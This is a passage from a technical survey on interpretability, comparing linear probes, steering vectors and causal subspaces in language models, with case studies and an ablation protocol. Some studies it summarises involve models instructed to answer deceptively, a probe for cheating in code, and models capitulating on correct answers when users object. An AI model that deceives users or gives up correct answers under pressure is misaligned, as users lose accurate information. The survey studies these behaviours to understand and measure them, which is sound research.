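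Giving all the vectors the same length is simpler than matching side effects, but it isn't a fair match. *SteerCheck* (2026), a procedure for auditing steering vectors, explains why. A small step cv has a side effect of about ½c²vᵀGv, where G is the sensitivity matrix from earlier, averaged over the neutral texts. If κ is the permitted side effect, the largest allowed c is √(2κ / vᵀGv), and a behaviour score s then changes by about

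√(2κ) · (∇s·v) / √(vᵀGv).

The length of v cancels out of this formula. Suppose one unit of direction A raises the score by 2 and one unit of direction B raises it by 1. For these unit vectors, vᵀGv is 0.04 for A and 0.0025 for B, so at equal length A raises the score twice as much but has 16 times the side effect. If the side effect can be at most 0.005, A can have a length of 0.5, which raises the score by 1, while B can have a length of 2, which raises it by 2.

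*SteerCheck* sets each vector's strength using only the neutral prompts, so nobody can tune the strength to the behaviour under test. How well the vectors' side effects match still depends on the choice of neutral text. Two vectors with equal side effects on encyclopedia sentences may disturb the task prompts to different degrees.

### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker made such a comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They tested directions from the family described earlier, which runs from a discriminant to the mean difference Δμ. These were Δμ itself and the directions given by 13 values of the penalty λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance per dimension. They used each direction as both a probe and a steering vector, at a layer about 44% of the way through the model.

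For truthfulness, the probes had to distinguish true from false answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a standard test of common misconceptions. The steering effect was the change in the model's log-probability margin between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probes had to classify Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses by sentiment. The steering prompts were the openings of reviews followed by "Overall, the experience was", and the effect was the change in the log-odds of words like "great" against words like "terrible".

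Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths and measured side effects on 200 sentences from Wikipedia. They compared all directions at the same level of side effects, which was the level Δμ produced at one moderate strength. That level was between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, depending on the model and concept.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe had a λ of about τ to 3τ, while the best steering direction had one between 10τ and 316τ. For truthfulness, the direction at τ had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of Δμ. In Gemma, Δμ was nearly useless as a probe for truthfulness (AUROC 0.60), but no direction in the family was clearly better for steering.

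We can explain most of this if we assume that only the component of a steering step along Δμ affects the behaviour. At the permitted side effect, the direction at τ could be applied 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as Δμ. Its cosine with Δμ was below 0.5 in every case, and multiplying the relative strength by this cosine predicts 33% to 63% of the effect of Δμ. Applied to the whole family, the same calculation correctly predicted where the best steering directions would lie in all six cases. It predicted the size of the effect less accurately. For truthfulness at τ, it predicted 38% in Llama and 33% in Gemma, but the measured values were 21% and 64%.

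Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, with fewer values of λ. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth, the best steering directions lay closer to Δμ than the best probes did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where Δμ did not steer at all. Sadeghi and Becker counted every direction within one standard error of the best as one of the best, so the two groups could overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they did not. The 60 results all come from the same three models and two concepts, so they are not independent. On a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a question, the probes steered 73% to 100% as strongly as Δμ.

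### An unstable optimum

It is less clear which direction steers best. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one part of the held-out data and tested it on another. The chosen direction steered 27% to 56% better than Δμ. However, they had fitted the probe on up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they fitted the directions on the steering prompts, most of this advantage disappeared. The table gives steering effects for sentiment as multiples of the effect of Δμ.

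| Model | Direction at τ, different texts | Direction at τ, matched texts | Chosen direction, different texts | Chosen direction, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

The sentiment probes had seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference, Δμ, when the texts were different. Matching the texts made the direction at τ much weaker relative to Δμ, and the best probes still differed from the best steering directions in all six combinations of model and concept.

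The best steering direction also depends on how one applies it. Sadeghi and Becker tried rotating the activation towards the direction instead of adding a vector. In the four combinations where rotation could reach the permitted side effect, the best steering directions still lay beyond the best probes. With rotation, an intermediate direction for truthfulness beat Δμ by 73% in Llama and 40% in Qwen. But the method favoured intermediate directions in these two models, because the rotation was adaptive and for those directions acted more strongly on the task prompts than on the neutral text.

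The study is good evidence that, for these two concepts, the most accurate discriminant is not the best steering vector. It doesn't support a general rule for choosing λ. It tested closed-form discriminants rather than trained logistic probes, and it measured shifts in probability, which may be too small to change an answer.

### Moving directions between models

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a direction from one model works in another. They fitted a linear map from model A's activations to model B's on 12,800 neutral texts, and a second map from B to A. They multiplied steering vectors by the map from A to B, because these vectors are displacements. Probe weights define functions of the activations, so they multiplied those by the transpose of the map from B to A.

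The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of B's own probes, and the transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of B's own mean differences. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of 12 cases, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because an AUROC near 1 falls only slightly when the classes move closer together. When detection is measured by the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and the probe kept the larger share in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may have weakened the steering vectors.

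The controls are more conclusive. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for displacements to move probes into Gemma, the probes kept at most 17% of their above-chance AUROC. When they used the rule for probes to move Gemma's mean differences into the other models, the mean differences had almost no steering effect. So the difference between functions and displacements matters in practice.

### Detecting invented entities

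When asked for the capital of Norlandia, which does not exist, Gemma 2 2B often makes one up. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports that, from layer 5 on, a linear probe distinguished questions about invented entities from questions about real ones without error.

Galeone and colleagues used a refusal direction, read from the model's output weights, to control the behaviour. The output matrix has one row per token, and adding a token's row to the final activation raises that token's logit. They averaged the rows for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I", then subtracted the average of the rows for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". They built one detection direction in the same way, from words that open cautious answers, such as "Unfortunately", and words that open confident ones. A second detection direction was the mean difference between activations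 for invented and real entities.

The first detection direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction (an angle of about 83°), and the second had a cosine of −0.06. Steering with the mean difference made the model invent more answers. Steering with the direction built from words reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, so a direction almost orthogonal to the refusal direction still had a considerable effect.

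The cosine of 0.12 may reflect the choice of words more than the model. Both word lists give "I" a positive weight and "The" a negative one, while "It" is positive in one list and negative in the other. If all the rows were orthogonal and equally long, these shared words alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and argue that this consistency rules out an artefact of token choice. But they used the same words in every model, so such an artefact would appear in all four.

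The mean difference avoids this problem, but it captures whether an entity exists, while the refusal direction captures how an answer begins. So a large angle between them doesn't show that a probe trained to predict refusals would fail to steer them.

Galeone and colleagues contrast this with output format. Gemma wraps JSON data in code fences, the markers that set off code in a document. Their format direction was the output row for an opening brace minus the row for a fence. This vector separated fenced from unfenced cases, and adding it in the last six layers removed the fences from every answer. None of 100 random directions had any effect. Adding the vector so late in the model raises the brace's logit almost directly, which makes the success less surprising.

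The format case also shows that the cosine doesn't predict whether steering will work. The mean difference between fenced and unfenced activations was nearly orthogonal to the format direction, just as the mean difference for invented entities was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction, yet the format was easy to control. Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the steering direction detects the property. The format direction did so almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had an AUC of about 0.7. This is still a hypothesis, since it rests on only two behaviours.

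They also tried rotating the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real entities. This test didn't include the original detection direction, so it is unclear how much the rotation contributed. In a pilot with 20 invented entities, every angle from 0° to 90° produced a refusal rate between 80% and 90%.

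### Tool calls and conflicting instructions

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes and mean differences in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model solved mathematics problems in steps, each under a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code", and ran a program in the "Code" steps. Chen and colleagues used activations at the marker that opens each heading to find directions that distinguish the two kinds of step. They then steered with each direction on 200 new problems to make the model run programs less often.

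| Direction | AUROC | Tool calls per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Mean difference, each coordinate rescaled by its variance | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The probe was the perfect detector, but steering with it prevented only 0.445 more calls per problem than steering with the random direction, while the mean difference prevented 1.445 more. Chen and colleagues gave all the vectors the same length, so unequal side effects could explain part of this gap, but only a large imbalance would explain a threefold difference. In Sadeghi and Becker's models, matching side effects allowed the probe end of the family only 1.3 to 1.5 times the strength of the mean difference.

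Accurate probes can also disagree with one another. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B contradictory instructions from the developer (in the system prompt) and the user, such as one asking for JSON and the other for plain prose. They predicted from the activations which instruction the model would follow. At each method's best layer, balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the mean difference, 0.92 for a logistic probe and 0.97 for a covariance-adjusted discriminant.

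Averaged over layers, the absolute cosine was 0.022 between the mean difference and the discriminant, 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic probe, and 0.296 between the logistic probe and the discriminant. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of about 0.016. The discriminant had almost no regularisation, so it probably put much of its weight on directions where activations hardly vary.

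Guessing is too weak a baseline for these accuracies. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompts were worded scored 0.80. The mean difference barely exceeded that, while the discriminant clearly captured information beyond the type of conflict and the wording.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to make the model follow the system prompt more often on four of the conflicts. Without steering, the model followed it in 13.2% of responses. The discriminant separated the outcomes best at the layer where they steered, but steering with it raised the rate only to 15.6%. Steering with the average of four logistic probes, one for each conflict, raised the rate to 53.0%. At a slightly lower steering strength, the average reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%. Averaging may have helped by cancelling the parts of each probe that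 were specific to its conflict.

So a direction built from probes can steer well, as Shafran and Geva also found when they restricted probes to a sensitive subspace. But the test with conflicting instructions didn't include the mean difference or a random direction, and the 53.0% is the highest result across the steering strengths tried, not confirmed on a separate set of prompts.

These percentages cover only responses that passed a filter for broken text. In one setting, an automatic check counted 27.6% of responses as following the system prompt, although 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops.

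### What failed steering does not show

If steering along a probe's direction has no effect, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on Llama, the best truthfulness probe had an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Steering with the mean difference shifted the answer margin by 0.455 nats at layer 10 but only 0.011 at layer 28. A researcher who tested only layer 28 might have concluded that the model was insensitive to truthfulness.

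Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared three omni-modal models, which accept several kinds of input. Steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through each model, while probes worked best at 29%, 81% and 100%. The best layers for probing and steering can also coincide. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studied two diffusion language models, which generate text by refining many positions at once. The models had the same architecture but different training losses. In one, probe accuracy peaked at layer 8 but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7. In the other, the study found no such mismatch, and steering was much stronger at layers 8 to 10 than at layers 5 to 7.

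Steering at one layer may also not be enough. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding probe weights at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the edit worked at first but faded within a few layers. Steering a range of layers did affect the output.

A steering test can also fail because the strength is wrong. Galeone and colleagues' format direction had no effect below a strength of 2.5 and removed every code fence above 3.5, so a single test at 2 would have missed its effect. The steering operation may also be unsuitable. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) compared ordinary addition with dual steering. Both promoted the target concept, but dual steering disturbed other concepts less with directions from either of two probes.

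Even a thorough search leaves some of these possibilities open. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 combinations of linear direction, layer and strength, and none reliably improved the model's answers. The same code successfully steered refusals, which makes a programming error unlikely. Steering also changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the conditions Liu examined more closely, so the edits did affect the output.

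A learned non-linear edit raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, correcting 140 answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. After so many attempts, p = 0.025 is only weak evidence that a better operation exists. A simpler explanation for the failures is that most of the signal did not exist yet when the model began its answer. The probe read the activation after the model had finished answering, and a probe at the end of the prompt was only 54.4% accurate, where chance is 50%. A direction that marks an answer as wrong may also contain no information about the right one.

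## Testing what happens when the decoded subspace is removed

Ablation tests whether a model can do without a component it already has, while steering tests how it responds to an added one. If removing a probe's subspace leaves the output unchanged, the model may not use the property, or it may have another copy of that information. If the output gets worse, the model may have lost the property, or the edit may have disturbed something else.

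### An ablation protocol

1. Fix the layer and the token positions. Choose the probe's subspace, a causal subspace from an intervention search, and a few dozen random subspaces, all of the same rank.
2. Ablate each one on held-out examples. Record the model's accuracy and also its margin, the log-probability of the right answer minus that of its main rival.
3. Repeat with mean replacement. If the rows of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace and h̄ is the average activation, zero replacement turns h into h − UᵀUh, and mean replacement turns it into h − UᵀU(h − h̄).
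4. Train new probes on the ablated activations and on later layers to check whether the property is still decodable.
5. Run the same ablations on unrelated tasks, and measure how far each one moves the activations.

Recording the margin helps because a model may use a coordinate and still answer correctly without it if the same information is available elsewhere. Suppose two coordinates are both +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and the model chooses the verb by the sign of the margin m = h₁ + h₂. Ablating the first coordinate halves the margin but leaves every answer correct, and accuracy drops only if both are ablated. A transformer can also copy the property again from another token in a later layer, so an edit at one position may have no lasting effect.

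New probes must be trained after the ablation because removing the original probe's weight vector doesn't always remove the information. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, ablating the probe's direction leaves half the signal in both channels, mixed with noise, and a new probe can partly recover it. Ablating the mean difference instead makes the two class averages equal, so the activations have no covariance with the label and a new least-squares probe cannot predict the label from them. Non-linear information may remain, as with amnesic probing.

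Zero replacement can cause damage unrelated to the property. Suppose an activation is (10, y), where y is +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, and the next layer divides the activation by its length, much as normalisation layers do. The second coordinate then becomes about ±0.1. The first coordinate carries no information because it is the same for every sentence, but setting it to zero makes the second coordinate ±1 after the division, about ten times its usual size. Mean replacement leaves this activation unchanged. However, the average of singular and plural activations can be a point that no sentence produces. A third option is to replace the component with the one from a randomly chosen sentence.

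### Criteria for a concept's subspace

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, define what it means for a subspace to hold all of a concept's information and nothing else. They split the activation h into its component in the subspace, h∥, and the remainder, h⊥. Let C be the concept's value, such as singular or plural, and X the next word. I(A; B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much one reveals about the other. An ideal subspace meets four conditions:

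- Erasure: the remainder contains no information about the concept, so I(C; h⊥) = 0.
- Encapsulation: the subspace contains all of it, so I(C; h∥) = I(C; h).
- Containment: once we know the concept's value, the subspace reveals nothing more about the next word, so I(X; h∥ | C) = 0.
- Stability: the remainder keeps all other information about the next word, so I(X; h⊥ | C) = I(X; h | C).

Guerner and colleagues calculate these quantities from the model's next-word probabilities, without a probe, so the quantities measure the information that the model's last step can extract.

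Correlated features complicate the test for erasure. Suppose a model produces only two verb forms, the singular "goes" 70% of the time and the plural "walk" 30% of the time. The verb's identity then reveals its number. Even if a researcher removes exactly the right direction, h⊥ still contains 0.88 bits of information about number, and the researcher would have to remove the verb's identity as well to reduce that to zero.

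To avoid this, they combine each h⊥ with an h∥ from an independently drawn context. In a context where the verb is "go", the model then produces "goes" 70% of the time and "go" 30% of the time, and it produces the two forms of "walk" in the same proportions. The choice of verb no longer reveals the number, so the correct subspace passes the test. However, some of these combinations never occur in ordinary text.

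They tested directions for verb number found with LEACE, a method for erasing linear information about a concept. The table shows the four criteria rescaled so that 1 is ideal.

| Model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |

A single direction carried about half of the information about grammatical number. Removing it left about a quarter of that information in the rest of the representation, along with almost all other information. Guerner and colleagues could not determine whether the shortfall came from correlated features that misled LEACE or from a non-linear encoding. Setting the component along this direction controlled whether both models generated singular or plural verbs. The same method failed for grammatical gender in a French version of GPT-2.

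### Removing what a date probe reads

Fadnavis and colleagues applied most of the ablation protocol to duration questions, such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% of these questions correctly. The probe predicted the sine and cosine of a date's position in the year, an encoding that places 31 December next to 1 January. They fitted the probe on prompts covering all 365 days and searched for the causal subspace on the duration questions.

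They place the probe at layer 20 in their introduction, but the main results and the appendix are for layer 1 of 26. At layer 1, the probe explained 98.1% of the variance (R² = 0.981). The table shows what happened when they removed rank-4 subspaces at that layer.

| Subspace removed | Accuracy lost (points) | Mean angle to causal subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Causal subspace | 42 | 0° |
| Top principal components | 18.5 | 86.7° |
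| Class averages | 18.5 | 87.3° |
| Gradients | 6 | 85.3° |
| Probe | 0.6 | 87.9° |
| LEACE | −1.0 | 86.8° |
| Random | 0.04 | 87.6° expected |

Removing the causal subspace lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing the probe's subspace had almost no effect. The angle between the two subspaces was about 88°, which the random-angle formula predicts for unrelated subspaces. The angle was similar for probes with other targets, such as the month, and for non-linear probes.

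Fadnavis and colleagues also computed the gradient of the loss at the last token for 332 questions. The main gradient directions were 2.3° closer to the causal subspace than expected by chance, and the smallest principal angle between them was 79.6°. The probe's angle to the gradient directions was 88.9°. Their theory predicts that a damage search will find the main gradient directions if the output is roughly linear and activations vary equally in all directions. The remaining 85° angle suggests that this approximation fails here, at least for edits as large as an ablation.

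The gradients were spread over many directions, with a participation ratio of 76. The team subtracted the average gradient before looking for the main directions, which would have removed any sensitive direction on which the gradient had the same sign for every question.

The damage from causal subspaces replicated in three other models:

| Model | Accuracy before | After removing causal subspace | After removing random subspaces |
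|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 43.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 51% |

These replications cover only half of the comparison, because the team does not report the effect of removing the probe's subspace in these models.

The whole comparison was repeated on two other tasks in Gemma 2 2B. On 25 single-digit additions, removing the causal subspace lowered accuracy from 100% to 32%, and removing the probe's subspace changed nothing. On 60 questions about movement along a number line, removing the causal subspace lowered accuracy from 20% to 0%, while removing the probe's subspace raised accuracy by 6 points. The probes for both tasks had an R² of 1.0. But in 2,304 dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labels for 25 or 60 prompts, so a perfect fit means little unless it holds on new prompts.

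Date probes can succeed even when the language model is untrained. In Pythia 1.4B with random initial weights, the probe's R² was 0.956, probably because random embeddings still give each month and number its own vector, so a linear probe can learn a value for each word. Training the model raised R² to 0.998, reducing unexplained variance from 4.4% to 0.2%. A high R² on dates is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to represent the calendar, although the improvement during training may be.

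### What the date experiment can establish

Fadnavis and colleagues found the causal subspace by searching for one whose removal most increases the model's loss, so it need not represent dates or durations. They write in the main text that they minimised the loss under ablation, but their appendix defines the subspace as one that maximises it. The negative losses they logged suggest that they minimised the negated loss, which is the same as maximising the loss.

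The large increase in loss suggests that removing the subspace disrupted more than the model's information about dates. The average loss rose by about 69 nats, which divides the probability of the correct answer by roughly 10³⁰. A model that lacked the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations would have a loss of 5.9 nats. In one of the team's tests, none of the model's answers began with a number after the ablation.

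The subspace may therefore carry a cue that a number should come next. Its share of the activation was 13.0% at the space after the month's name and 11.3% at the final "is", but only about 5% at the names of the months. In layer 1, the autoencoder features most aligned with the subspace responded to forms of "to be". Swapping the subspace's component between two questions would be a better test. If the subspace represents the duration, the model should then give the other question's answer.

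General damage does not fully explain the results, though. With the same subspace removed, the model still answered all 160 arithmetic and counting questions correctly. On 80 questions about how many items remain after some are taken away, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The most likely next word changed in 3 of 20 ordinary text completions.

The size of the edit alone does not explain the damage either. The causal ablation removed a component about 19% as long as the activation, compared with 4% for random subspaces of the same rank. But removing the span of 50 sparse-autoencoder features removed a component 58% as long as the activation, and accuracy fell only from 39.5% to 28.0%. All of these ablations set the removed component to zero, so the loss of its average value may account for some of the damage.

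The subspace also depends partly on the wording of the questions. On a second set of templates, removing it lowered accuracy from 17.5% to 8.5%, which left about half of the model's correct answers intact.

The causal subspace itself contains redundancy. Removing any one of its four basis directions raised the loss by only 0.08 to 0.51 nats, and the four increases add up to 1.16 nats. Removing all four together raised the loss by 68.8 nats, so testing only single directions would have missed most of the effect.

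The small loss from removing the probe's subspace is good evidence that the model did not need those particular directions at the edited site. It is weaker evidence that the model did not need the date, for three reasons:

- Fadnavis and colleagues do not report training new probes after the ablation, so date information may have remained.
- In the appendix, they place the edit at "the pre-token position", which seems to mean the last token before the answer, although their pseudocode does not restrict it to one position. If they edited only the last token, later layers could still read the dates from their own tokens.
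- They removed the subspace only at layer 1. Their attribution estimates for attention heads peaked at layer 24 and were among the lowest at layer 1, so most of the calculation probably happens later.

The choice of probe may also have contributed to the large angle. The only check with a stated ridge penalty used λ = 1.0 with at least 2,190 prompts, so λ/n was below 0.0005. Such a weak penalty allows large weights on directions where activations hardly vary. Consistent with this, the probe's subspace contained 3% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace. But the subspace built from class averages, which does not favour these low-variance directions, was also about 87° from the causal subspace, so the weak penalty can't be the whole explanation.

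That subspace also shows that the angle can fail as a measure of effect. Its squared cosines with the causal subspace sum to only 0.012 out of a possible 4, yet removing it caused a loss of 18.5 points, 44% of the loss from removing the causal subspace. The team's bound on the effect of an ablation doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. Removing the top principal components caused an equal loss, which suggests that the loss may have more to do with variance than with dates.

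### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can also combine parts the model uses with parts it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated these parts with a sparse autoencoder. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. Their probe, a truth direction at layer 20, distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

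If feature i has direction dᵢ and strength fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately the sum of fᵢ(w·dᵢ). Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways:

- by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how well the feature's direction aligns with the probe;
- by the average size of ∇m·dᵢ, where m is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". This measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature.

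The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200. This overlap is well above the 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance, but most of the features that align best with the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

They then subtracted fᵢdᵢ for selected features and counted how often the answer flipped between "True" and "False". Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. Reaching 27% required removing 54 shared features, while removing 16 of them flipped 13%. The gap was narrower when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

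Further tests with 16 features gave different results. The table gives averages over five seeds for the data sample. The second column is the relative change in the probe's own score.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
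| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the entire probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model was sensitive to it. Removing the features in the first row flipped almost as many. Tiwari and colleagues had found these features by learning which ones reproduce the probe's score, without using the model's answers. This method accounts for how strongly each feature fires, which the ranking by alignment ignores. A feature with a large weight contributes little to the probe's score or to the answer if it is rarely active. The experiment therefore shows that probe weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses, although the features' contributions to the probe's score were a good guide here.

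In a test on 800 statements, removing shared features changed 86 of the model's answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Some imbalance is expected because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but "True" answers also flipped at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of "False" answers). Shared features might carry information about each statement, or they might push every answer towards "True" by a similar amount. Replacing each feature's strength with its average would help to distinguish these possibilities, because it would leave a constant push in place.

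Removing more features did not always have a larger effect. The flip rate rose to 31% after removing 96 shared features, then fell to 10% after removing all 126, because the last 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Removing a whole set of features can therefore have a weak effect even when some of them have strong effects that cancel out.

The choice of probe matters here too. Tiwari and colleagues also fitted logistic probes with different penalties, all at least 98% accurate on the training data. The 30 features with the largest weights under the strongest penalty were almost entirely different from the top 30 in the unpenalised probe. They therefore used a truth direction that can be computed without choosing a penalty.

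Splitting a probe into features also works only if the autoencoder preserves the information the probe uses. For another probe, which detected cheating in computer code, the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's margin. Removing features aligned with this probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstructions but almost none on the original activations. Tiwari and colleagues therefore drew no causal conclusions from that case.

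### Ablating directions of different accuracy

Removing a direction that predicts behaviour better than chance may still have no measurable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They asked eight models trivia questions and objected to the answers in several ways. For questions where a model sometimes capitulated and sometimes kept its answer, they took the mean difference between its activations just before the two kinds of reply.

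They tested each direction on held-out questions and called it usable if its AUROC was at least 0.70, a threshold they had set in advance. In three models, they fitted the direction at one layer and removed it at every layer, so that later layers could not add it back. The table orders the models by AUROC.

| Model | AUROC | Capitulation rate before | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
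| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Only the most accurate direction had a clear effect when removed, and almost three quarters of the capitulations remained. The direction in the 1.5B model predicted capitulation better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but removing it made no detectable difference.

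Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's accuracy predicts whether the model uses it, but three directions from three different models are weak evidence for this. The effect in Qwen2.5 7B is 6.2 points larger than in Llama, which is unlikely to be chance, but only 2.7 points larger than in Qwen2.5 1.5B, about one standard error of the difference. The Llama result is also weaker because 13% of the replies in that test were repetition loops, both with and without the ablation.

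Aamir and Bin Adil also did not test the removal of random directions in Qwen2.5 7B as a control. Their negative control was the weak direction in the 1.5B model, which doesn't show how the 7B model would respond to removing an arbitrary direction at every layer.

The direction may partly encode the kind of objection. Each model received each kind only once per question, so capitulating and firm replies to the same question always followed different kinds. As a check, the researchers fitted a separate direction within each kind of objection. These directions had positive cosines with the main direction in all eight models, from 0.28 to 0.81, so the main direction probably doesn't mainly encode the kind of objection.

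Aamir and Bin Adil postponed a fourth test, on Qwen2.5 14B, to stay within their budget. That model's direction had an AUROC of 0.720, and they predict that removing it will have no effect.

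## Deciding what the evidence allows one to claim

A comparison of directions mainly shows how much the probe's direction overlaps with a causal direction and whether editing the activation along the probe's direction changes the output. Neither result is enough to decide whether the model uses the property, but together they limit what a researcher can claim.

### Four combinations of overlap and effect

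In the table, an overlap counts as high if it is well above a shuffled-label baseline and close to the agreement between repeated runs of the same method. An effect is a change in the output that is clearly larger than the changes random edits of the same length produce.

| Overlap | Effect of editing the probe's direction | Strongest claim | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
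| High | Yes | On the tested inputs, the output responds to this direction, and a search by intervention finds nearly the same one | Both methods picked up a correlated property; the search combined unrelated directions | Swap between inputs that differ only in the property; repeat the search with a wrong target |
| High | No | The two methods agree, but this edit does not change the output | The model has another copy; other dimensions of the causal subspace suffice; accuracy is too coarse a measure | Record the margin; edit the whole subspace, and more layers and positions |
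| Low | Yes | The output responds to the probe's direction, although the search found a different one | A small shared part has the whole effect; there is a second route; the edit does general damage | Split the probe's direction and edit each part |
| Low | No | The property is decodable, and this edit does not change the output | The fitting method chose a poor direction; the model has another copy; the layer is wrong | Refit the probe with a stronger penalty; train a new probe after ablation; try other layers |

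A finding of low overlap and no effect can change when the probe is fitted differently. In Llama-2-7B, a least-squares probe for birth year had low overlap with the DAS direction and no effect on the output, but a ridge probe fitted to the same data lay much closer to the DAS direction and did change the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ridge penalty by the probe's effect under intervention. Anyone who does this should report the overlap for every penalty tried, because selecting for the effect probably also selects for overlap.

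A probe direction can overlap strongly with the causal subspace and still have little effect when ablated if the subspace has several dimensions. In Fadnavis and colleagues' date experiment, almost all the damage came from removing the four basis directions together. A probe that matched one of the four would have overlapped perfectly with the causal subspace, but ablating it alone would have done little damage.

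A high overlap and a clear effect aren't enough to justify naming a direction after a property, because editing along it may also change other properties. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked in two language models for features that represent each of these concepts. Most features were sensitive to only one concept, but steering a concept's best feature often affected several concepts. A researcher who wants to call a direction a sentiment direction should therefore also measure its effect on tense and voice.

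### Why overlap alone settles neither side

Let p be the probe's unit vector and c the causal direction's, with p·c = 0.3, so the angle between them is about 73°. Even at this angle, adding αp to the activation moves it 0.3α along c, so a push along p only has to be about 3.3 times as long as a push along c to move the activation equally far in that direction. However, most of the longer push, 0.95α, is orthogonal to c and may have side effects.

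Ablating p has a much smaller effect. It subtracts (p·h)p, which reduces the component along c by 0.3(p·h). If p·h and c·h vary equally and their correlation is also 0.3, the component along c shrinks on average by only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Adding a probe direction can therefore steer the model even when ablating it has almost no effect.

A high cosine is also inconclusive, because the causal direction may itself be an artefact. In the earlier example of a dormant route, the first coordinate carries the subject's number, but no later layer reads it. An interchange search returns the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, and a perfect probe returns (1, 0). Their cosine is 0.71, about 45 times the chance level in 4,096 dimensions, although the network ordinarily chooses the verb without using either direction. Some overlap is almost guaranteed here, since interchanges and probes both work only along directions that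 distinguish the inputs. Parasite features raise the same problem. Sutter and colleagues controlled carrying in Llama's sums through a plane that the model hardly needed for addition.

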